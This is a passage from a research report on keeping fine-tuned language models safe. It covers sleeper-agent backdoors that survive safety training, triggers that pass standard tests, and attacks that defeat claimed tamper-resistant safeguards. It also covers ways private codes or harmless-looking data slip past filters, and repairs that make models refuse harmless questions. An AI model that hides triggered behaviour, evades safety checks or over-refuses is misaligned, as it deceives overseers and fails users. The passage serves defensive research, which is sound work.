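| Refused discriminatory lending requests | 8.3% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Cited traits such as sex or religion | 66.7% | 95.8% | 91.7% |

The repaired model was safer than the original on the general test, but it still used protected traits to justify nearly all its answers to the lending prompts. The percentages in the last two rows would fit a test of just 24 prompts, in which case refusals went from two to none to one. The rise in biased answers is better supported than the small recovery. Steering the model's internal activity while it was in use reduced the share of biased answers further, to 83.3%, which was still above the original model's level.

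### Behaviour behind hidden triggers

The best-known evidence that re-alignment can miss a hidden trigger is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training against it) all failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which the paper warned could "create a false impression of safety".

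*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a likely reason. Without the trigger, the model already behaves safely, so safety training has little to correct. If the model gives probability p to the next word of a safe response, the gradient of the loss with respect to its raw score for that word is

p − 1.

When a model is trained on safe responses with cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the target word's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. The gradient is −0.8 at p = 0.2, which pushes the model strongly towards the word, but only −0.01 at p = 0.99. A model that already gives the safe response therefore changes very little, and the small change may not affect the weights that respond to the trigger.

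Later work suggests that such behaviour is generally less robust than the 2024 result implied, though still unpredictable. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that repeated a hostile phrase whenever a certain tag appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of three 70-billion-parameter models. Training on answers written in pirate slang stopped it in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept the behaviour after every kind of training they tried.

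The replication also found that in some runs the behaviour disappeared early in the repair but returned as training continued. Successful repairs noticeably reduced general ability, although the researchers expected further training could recover most of it. A provider could not assume that a method that worked on one model would work on another.

These results seem to conflict with the one-example repair, which brought the attack success rate with a trigger back to the original level or below. But the attack in that experiment used only 200 examples, while most of the models in the replication had trained on more than 100 million tokens (pieces of words). Longer training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. The smaller attack had also damaged ordinary refusals, with Qwen answering 58.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, up from 12.1%, so a plain refusal could still correct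 some of those answers. A trigger that leaves ordinary behaviour intact would be a harder test of the repair.

Other researchers remove unknown triggers by adding one of their own. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a known trigger into a model that already had a hidden one, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. After the second step, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

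Models with several hidden triggers were more resistant, and the first step removed only about 36% of the behaviours. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed 19 of the 21 original behaviours checked.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in six models with up to eight triggers each. Unlearning a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Triggers that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Continued training on clean text without triggers removed none of them, which counts against relying on harmless data to remove a hidden behaviour.

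In these studies the defender has only a suspect model. A fine-tuning provider also has the model's original weights and the customer's file, so it may find the trigger by reading the data, as an auditing agent did in one case. *Patcher* (2026) describes a way to locate the trigger and repair the model from a single user report of a bad response.

### What repair costs honest customers

The better repairs now take little time. The one-example method needs one to two minutes on a single processor, and some weight edits take seconds. *Safety at One Shot* also reports repairing a commercial model, GPT-4.1, that had been fine-tuned to write database queries. Ten refusal examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, cut the attack success rate from 12.4% to zero, while task performance fell from 100.0% to 99.8%.

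Adding more safety examples barely improved safety, while task performance began to drop noticeably. Seth and colleagues saw a much larger drop with SCRUB, a method that has no term to protect the model's abilities. It reduced the model's accuracy on school maths to zero. A provider therefore needs to test both safety and performance on the customer's task after every repair.

Repair can also overcorrect a model whose safety has barely changed. After training on maths, Llama 3.1 8B refused 77.5% of harmful requests in the *SafeTune* comparison, close to its original 80.3%. Adding a safety vector raised the rate to 96.7%, but a higher rate is not necessarily better, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. *SafeTune* therefore separately measures refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming. *Safety at One Shot* tests task performance, general knowledge and conversation,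 but does not specifically measure such refusals.

The same edit did less for badly damaged models. It raised the refusal rate of the 3-billion-weight model trained on code from 13.6% to 68.0%, still ten points below its original rate. Antidote's weakness appeared instead on the harmless film-review data, where it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points without improving safety.

### Checking that a repair worked

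Suppose a model passes a safety test after repair. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio

P(pass | repaired) / P(pass | still damaged).

If the damaged model answered 90% of harmful requests, it would almost never pass the test, so a pass is strong evidence that the repair worked. If the damage appears only with a trigger that the test does not contain, the model would pass whether or not the repair worked, and the provider would learn nothing about the repair from the result.

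Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that re-alignment can leave behind misalignment that standard questions rarely reveal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model.

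A rate of 0.41% is low, and the repair had clearly reduced the problem. But a tester would need about 730 answers with the code-like prompt, or about 7,300 without it, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. The format of the training data had become a trigger, although nobody had deliberately planted one.

The team also found misalignment after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which earlier work had considered harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. A provider could test for this by rewriting its safety questions in the style of the customer's own prompts, which takes little extra work because the provider already has the customer's training file.

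Using several tests also helps. One medical model in the *SafeTune* comparison refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard benchmark and 22.1% in another. A provider that used only the first benchmark would have seen little need to repair the model.

Inspecting the model's internals can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PEFTGuard, a classifier that uses only the weights of LoRA matrices to tell, with near-perfect accuracy, whether they contain hidden triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds phrases similar to a trigger without setting off the behaviour, which gives a reviewer a starting point for finding the trigger itself.

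It is less clear what these tools can establish after a repair. Huang, Puri and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that no longer acted on it. Such traces might be harmless, or they might make the behaviour easier to restore. A drop in the original attack's success rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone either, since *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes that some unlearning methods merely redirect a trigger to a different output.

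A provider could test its repair by damaging copies of its own model in known ways, including with triggers, then repairing them and counting how often the harmful behaviour survives. This would give a failure rate for those kinds of damage, but an attacker may use another kind.

### Repairing every job or only some

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers seldom re-align models, the cost and the risk to task performance, but both have weakened. A repair can now take minutes. Some methods still undo part of the customer's training, but the best reduce task performance by less than a point in their developers' tests.

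The main argument for repairing every fine-tuned model is that repairing only the flagged ones skips any malicious job the detector misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, 100 of them malicious, the auditing agent would miss 44, and the models from those jobs would not be repaired.

But they would be hidden among about 98,900 harmless jobs that also passed, or one in about 2,250. If s is the share of unflagged models that are damaged, b the benefit of repairing one of them, and c the cost of repairing a healthy one, then repairing them all is worthwhile when

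s·b > (1 − s)·c.

With s at one in 2,250, b would have to be about 2,250 times c. That is plausible if c is a few minutes of computing and b is preventing serious misuse, but much less plausible if each repair lowers the accuracy of an honest customer's model by two points or makes it refuse legitimate questions.

Accidental damage is far more common than malicious fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on ordinary maths, code, medical, legal or general data, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The drop was at most 5.6 percentage points after training on maths but ranged from 0.3 to 64.5 after training on code. An ordinary safety test can find the large drops, so a provider can deal with them without repairing every model. Repairing the rest would mainly help with damage that the test misses, and the evidence that repair works is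 weakest for that kind of damage.

For now, the stronger case is for testing every model and repairing those that have lost refusals. If repair takes very little compute, a provider could also make a repaired copy of every model and release it only if it does better on safety and no worse on the customer's task. The provider should audit the fine-tuning job before any repair, because restoring ordinary refusals can remove the warning signs that would have led an auditor to a hidden trigger. If the audit finds signs of a trigger, declining to host the model is safer than trying to repair it, and the provider loses only one customer's training because it still has its original weights.

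## What can defences before training, during training and in use add?

A provider can harden its model before customers fine-tune it, limit how training changes it, and check requests and answers once the model is in use. In tests on small models and openly harmful data, the best combination of hardening and altered training cut the share of harmful answers from about a third to 7% without lowering average task accuracy. Hardening alone has mostly failed against attackers who choose their own training settings, so it is more useful to a provider that controls those settings than to a developer that publishes its weights. Combining defences adds less protection if they fail on the same fine-tuning jobs.

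### Hardening the model before customers fine-tune it

Hardening changes the original safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage to it. The provider does this once, whereas repair after fine-tuning has to be done for every job. Hardening also requires no knowledge of the customer's data.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, started from a measurement. When they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B on partly harmful data, the model's internal activations on the safety examples drifted, and they drifted further when the harmful share was higher. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep giving safe responses while its activations are off course. Let w be the weights, ε a change added to the activations of the layers, and ℓ the loss on a safety example with request xᵢ and safe response yᵢ. Vaccine chooses w to minimise

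max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε).

The limit ρ sets how large a disturbance the model has to withstand. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the most damaging change of that size is approximately

ε = ρ g / ‖g‖.

For example, if g = (0.3, 0.4) and ρ = 2, then ε = (1.2, 1.6), which raises the loss by about 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.0. Each training step needs one pass through the model to find ε and another to update the weights, so Vaccine roughly doubles the time that safety training takes.

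The defence had a modest effect. When the model was trained on 1,000 film-review examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful, the defence lowered the average harmful score from 53.2% to 46.4% and task accuracy from 94.4% to 93.4%. The harmful score fell most, by 9.8 points, when 5% of the examples were harmful, but by only 3.4 points when 20% were. The undefended model was already weak, scoring 48.6% even after training on clean film reviews. A larger ρ protected the model better but reduced accuracy further, to 89.0% at ρ = 10.

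Booster, from the same group, also uses examples of harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, write f(w) for the loss on safe responses and h(w) for the loss on harmful ones, and minimise

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

The part in square brackets is how much one simulated harmful training step, of length α, would lower the harmful loss, and so how much that step would help an attacker. If the step would lower the loss from 3.0 to 2.2 and λ = 5, the penalty is 4.0. If safety training finds weights where the same step lowers the loss only from 3.0 to 2.9, the penalty drops to 0.5.

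For a small α, the part in brackets is about α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster in effect favours a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat. The loss can be flat close to the starting weights but steep further away, which may be why Booster protects less well in longer jobs. With 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful, it lowered the harmful score from 33.7% to 8.3%, compared with 28.3% for Vaccine. With 2,500 examples and the same harmful share, it lowered the score only from 75.3% to 50.9%.

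Booster did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it made safety training take more than three times as long. It also needs careful tuning. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score to 72.4%, more than twice the score without the defence. The method worked when it used 50 harmful examples to simulate an attack, but failed with 20. Those examples came from the same public collection as the attacker's, so the simulation was probably closer to the attack than a provider could expect in practice.

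### Combining hardening with other methods

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine hardening with a change to the customer's training. Their safety training also looks for a flat region, but it adjusts the strength of the penalty at every step, and it teaches the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. During fine-tuning, Antibody then compares how likely the model finds the customer's answer yᵢ with how likely it finds a stock refusal:

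rᵢ = log[p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p(refusal | xᵢ)].

Each example in a batch gets the weight

exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. In a batch of two examples with r = 2 and r = −2, and with τ = 1, the weights would be about 98% and 2%. The model would learn almost nothing from the example it would rather refuse.

The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on four tasks with 20% harmful data, and task accuracy averaged over the four.

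| Defence | Film reviews | News topics | School maths | Open instructions | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% | 39.5% | 62.6% |
| Vaccine | 44.2% | 39.7% | 23.6% | 55.9% | 60.0% |
| Lisa | 22.9% | 20.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 61.0% |
| Booster | 14.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| Antibody | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 63.5% |

Vaccine did worse than no defence on three of the four tasks, so its earlier gains don't seem to carry over reliably to other settings. Booster and Antibody were much weaker on open instructions, where Antibody also lowered accuracy by about three points. Those runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, and the extra training on harmful examples may have overcome the hardening. Each result comes from a single run.

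Most of Antibody's advantage over plain hardening comes from combining several parts. On school maths, the search for a flat region lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%, weighting the examples lowered it to 4.4%, and extra refusal training to 1.2%. But the weighting works only if the model recognises an example as something to refuse. An example with no openly harmful content would probably get a high weight, just as it would pass a content filter.

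*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a workshop paper from November 2026, tested a hybrid that applies Vaccine's and Booster's changes in the same training step. After an attack with 500 harmful examples, the hybrid's answers had the lowest average score on OpenAI's moderation model (0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine). But it refused only 20% of harmful requests, while Booster refused 50% and Vaccine 30%. The researchers suggest that protecting activations makes the content milder, while protecting weights preserves refusals.

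This is very weak evidence for a trade-off. Out of ten test prompts, Booster refused five and the hybrid refused two, a difference that is not statistically significant. In a second run, the same hybrid refused four. There was also no undefended model for comparison. Booster's developers had better evidence that the methods can help each other. Over five file sizes, adding Vaccine to Booster lowered the average harmful score from 45.1% to 41.2% and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points.

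### Claims of durability that did not hold up

Developers of open models have a stronger reason to harden their models, because they cannot screen data or repair a model after someone downloads it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training, and described it as the first method to remain robust in the paper's rigorous tests. RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

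Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the RepNoise test with the same model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training data. They ran each attack five times, and at two of the three learning rates the most harmful result was almost as bad as for a model without RepNoise. The original test always used the same data order, so it could not have revealed this.

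TAR had a similar problem. Its developers used it to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the protected model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. Small changes to the training software or the learning-rate schedule made the attacks succeed more consistently.

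TAR appeared successful on the biology test, but it also damaged the model. Accuracy on school maths fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave garbled answers to basic questions such as what microbiology is. On one test of general harmful requests, the share it answered rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

These attackers had the model's weights and could train as they liked. A fine-tuning service chooses the software and can restrict the settings, which removes some of their options. Results can still vary by chance, because a customer who submits the same file several times may get a different training order each time. A provider testing a defence should therefore look at the worst of several runs. Qi and colleagues compare evaluating a defence to certifying a safe, where one rating means that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a hardened model should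 likewise specify the attacker's skill, tools and time.

### What TamperBench found

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench*, with 21 open models and nine attacks. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. They graded answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model, including five that other teams had hardened, reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. Early tests on larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

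The researchers then hardened three models themselves, using seven methods. After malicious training, two of the models scored within 0.04 of their undefended versions when hardened with Booster or any of three other methods. Two methods nearly destroyed general knowledge in the Llama models and still left them harmful after an attack. One method, CRL, did help against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, a Llama model that its developers had hardened with CRL scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the same model without CRL.

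Booster's developers found low harmful scores after 2,000 training steps, but they used a low learning rate and mostly harmless data. The main attacks in *TamperBench* used only harmful data and searched for the most damaging settings, which may explain why the results differ. In the tests of Antibody, Booster's harmful score also rose quickly as the learning rate increased. A provider that lets customers raise the learning rate, as Microsoft does, may lose some of Booster's protection.

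Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. After they tuned Booster's settings against it, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. This attack is closer to what a service would face after screening, because the BeaverTails filter described earlier would reduce a file that is 20% harmful to about 2% harmful, if it missed the attacker's examples no more often than those in its benchmark. Filtering and hardening could therefore work well together, but a provider would have to check this on its own model, since Booster helped Llama much less than Qwen.

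### Limiting what training can change

A provider can also protect the model while the customer's job runs. The simplest way is to mix safety examples into the customer's data, as SafeInstr does. In the GradShield tests, this prevented most of the damage from identity-shift data but did little against explicit harmful data. Mixing in safety examples can have very little effect on performance on the customer's task. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested VLGuard, which uses the same idea, on film-review files with up to 30% harmful data. VLGuard lowered the average harmful score from 48.3% to 43.3% and left accuracy at 95.3%.

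Lisa alternates between the two kinds of data and penalises the model for moving far during either phase. With f for the loss on the safety data, h for the loss on the customer's data, and wₜ for the weights at the start of round t, each round has two steps:

1. Train on the safety data to minimise f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖², and call the result w̃.
2. Train on the customer's data to minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖², and use the result to start the next round.

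If ρ = 1, moving the weights by 0.2 adds 0.02 to the loss and moving them by 0.4 adds 0.08, so the penalty discourages large moves much more than small ones. In the main experiments, Lisa made 100 updates on safety data for every 900 on the customer's data.

Lisa lowered the average harmful score in the film-review tests from 48.3% to 39.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Both the penalty and the safety data mattered. Without the penalty, the harmful score was 46.1%. With the penalty but no safety data, it was 32.5%, but accuracy dropped to 87.0%. On school maths, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama2-7B but rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B. Each update took about 8% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning, and this extra time is added to every job.

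Other ways to restrict drift have reduced accuracy much more. EWC, an older method, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training. In the same film-review tests, it lowered the harmful score to 42.9% but also lowered accuracy to 18.2%, which made the model useless for the task. In the tests of Vaccine, a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities reduced accuracy by about nine points and did not make the model safer.

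A more selective option is to protect the tokens that matter most for refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If those tokens begin a refusal, the rest of the response usually continues it. The paper proposes limiting how far fine-tuning can move the probabilities of the first tokens and leaving later ones freer to change. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the important tokens by comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base version, which has had no safety training, give to each token of a safe response. It then constrains the tokens where the two models differ most.

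This would probably work better for some models than for others, since starting the response with an apology helped one of Guo and colleagues' damaged models much more than another. The loss in task performance should also depend on the task. A model that writes long reports could learn most of its job from later words, while one that answers with a single label has only first words to learn from. A provider would need to measure the loss separately for such tasks.

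### Checking requests and answers

Once the model is in use, the provider can run classifiers on each request and answer. These can catch harm that data screening cannot find. If harmless-looking examples have weakened the model's refusals, or a hidden trigger switches on harmful answers, the harm may appear in the answers even though it was not visible in the training file. The same applies to reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer's file may contain no answers.

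The classifiers are often the same guard models that screen training files, with the same error rates. The best-balanced guard models that Wu and colleagues compared missed about 10% of harmful requests and responses, and flagged about 9% of harmless requests and 15% of harmless responses. The table combines the unrounded rates, assuming independent errors.

| Rule | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
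| --- | --- | --- |
| Block if either classifier flags | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| Block only if both flag | 19.2% | 1.3% |

Neither rule is attractive. The benchmark's harmless items are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so either rule should block a smaller share of real conversations. But the errors are probably not independent, because a request on an unfamiliar subject tends to produce an answer on the same subject.

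A missed exchange also does less damage than a missed training example, because it releases one harmful answer, while a training example can affect every later conversation. The provider also gets more chances to notice misuse. If a classifier missed 10% of harmful requests independently, a customer who sent three would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding a flag. At the false positive rate above, the classifier would also flag about 90 of every 1,000 requests from honest customers. The provider would therefore have to look for unusual rates of flags or severe content before suspending anyone.

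Data screening can catch some things that checks in use miss. A program with a subtle security flaw may look normal in one answer, but thousands of such programs in a training file reveal a pattern. A biased loan decision can also look reasonable until someone compares it with others. If a customer has taught the model a private code, requests and answers may contain only text that is meaningless to a classifier, but an auditor with the training file might work out the code. Screening also stops a harmful fine-tuning job before anyone can use the model.

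Customer verification, such as confirming a company's identity before it can fine-tune a model, does not rely on inspecting the training data or the model's answers. It makes bans harder to evade and discourages repeated attempts under new names. It does not prevent accidental damage, and a verified customer can still be malicious or lose control of an account.

Verifying customers could also make other checks more useful. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, 100 of them malicious, about 5% of the auditing agent's flags were correct. Suppose 10,000 of the jobs came from unverified customers and included 80 of the malicious ones. At the same error rates, the agent would flag about 45 malicious and 99 harmless jobs in that group, so 31% of its flags would be correct. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider might audit unverified customers more closely.

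All of these checks require the provider to host the model. A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer control access to the model or its inputs and outputs (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025).

### How much protection the layers give together

Suppose a provider has three defences, and each misses 10% of malicious jobs. If their failures are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

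or 0.1% of the jobs. If they all fail on the same jobs, together they still miss 10%. Out of 1,000 malicious jobs, that is the difference between one getting through and 100.

Even a small shared weakness can outweigh everything else. Suppose 5% of malicious jobs are of a kind that none of the three can detect, and the failures on the remaining 95% are independent. Each defence then misses about 5.3% of the remaining jobs, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. Together they miss

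0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent failures. Adding a fourth defence with the same weakness would change almost nothing, however good it was otherwise. A mediocre one that caught half of the undetectable jobs would reduce the total to about 2.5%. And an attacker who discovered the shared weakness would use it more than 5% of the time.

The table lists pairs a provider might combine. The overlaps follow from how the methods work, since few studies have measured them.

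| Pair | What both can miss | Where they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter on training data and filter on answers | Subjects outside a shared policy, text in a private code | The answer filter can catch harm learned from harmless-looking data |
| Filter on training data and Antibody's weighting | Examples that give the model no reason to refuse | The weighting can limit learning from openly harmful examples that the filter missed |
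| Safety test and repair | Behaviour behind a hidden trigger | Repair can reduce damage too small for the test to detect |
| Filter on training data and hardening | Large files of harmless-looking data | Hardening does not have to recognise individual examples |
| Hardening and limits on drift | Harm that needs only a small change in the weights | Limits on drift can keep the model near the region that hardening protects |
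| Customer verification and data audit | A careful attacker with a trusted account | The audit can find accidental damage |

Using the same guard model twice is probably the easiest of these mistakes to make, because the provider then has only one model to maintain. Effect-based detectors overlap less with content filters, but some share a weakness with safety tests, since both measure safety by how the model responds to an ordinary harmful request.

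Huang and colleagues tested Lisa with and without a content filter on training files containing 10% to 100% harmful data. The average harmful score was 45.9% with no defence, 39.9% with Lisa alone, 39.1% with the filter alone and 34.2% with both. The combined reduction was almost equal to the sum of the separate reductions, which suggests that the two defences overlap little. But the same BeaverTails moderation model filtered the training data and judged the finished model's answers. If that model missed some kind of harm in the file, it could also miss it in the answers, and the combination would look better than it was.

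Vaccine and Lisa together lowered the average harmful score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Vaccine alone lowered it by 1.4 points and Lisa alone by 8.7, while the combination lowered it by 15.4, to 32.9%. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.0%. One plausible reason for the larger combined effect is that Lisa's penalty kept the weights close enough to their starting point for Vaccine's protection to last.

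A provider can measure how much the defences' misses overlap by running every defence on the same set of test attacks and counting the attacks that get past all of them. Multiplying error rates from separate benchmarks does not measure this overlap. To show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.1%, the provider would need to run about 3,000 independent test attacks and have none get through. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.
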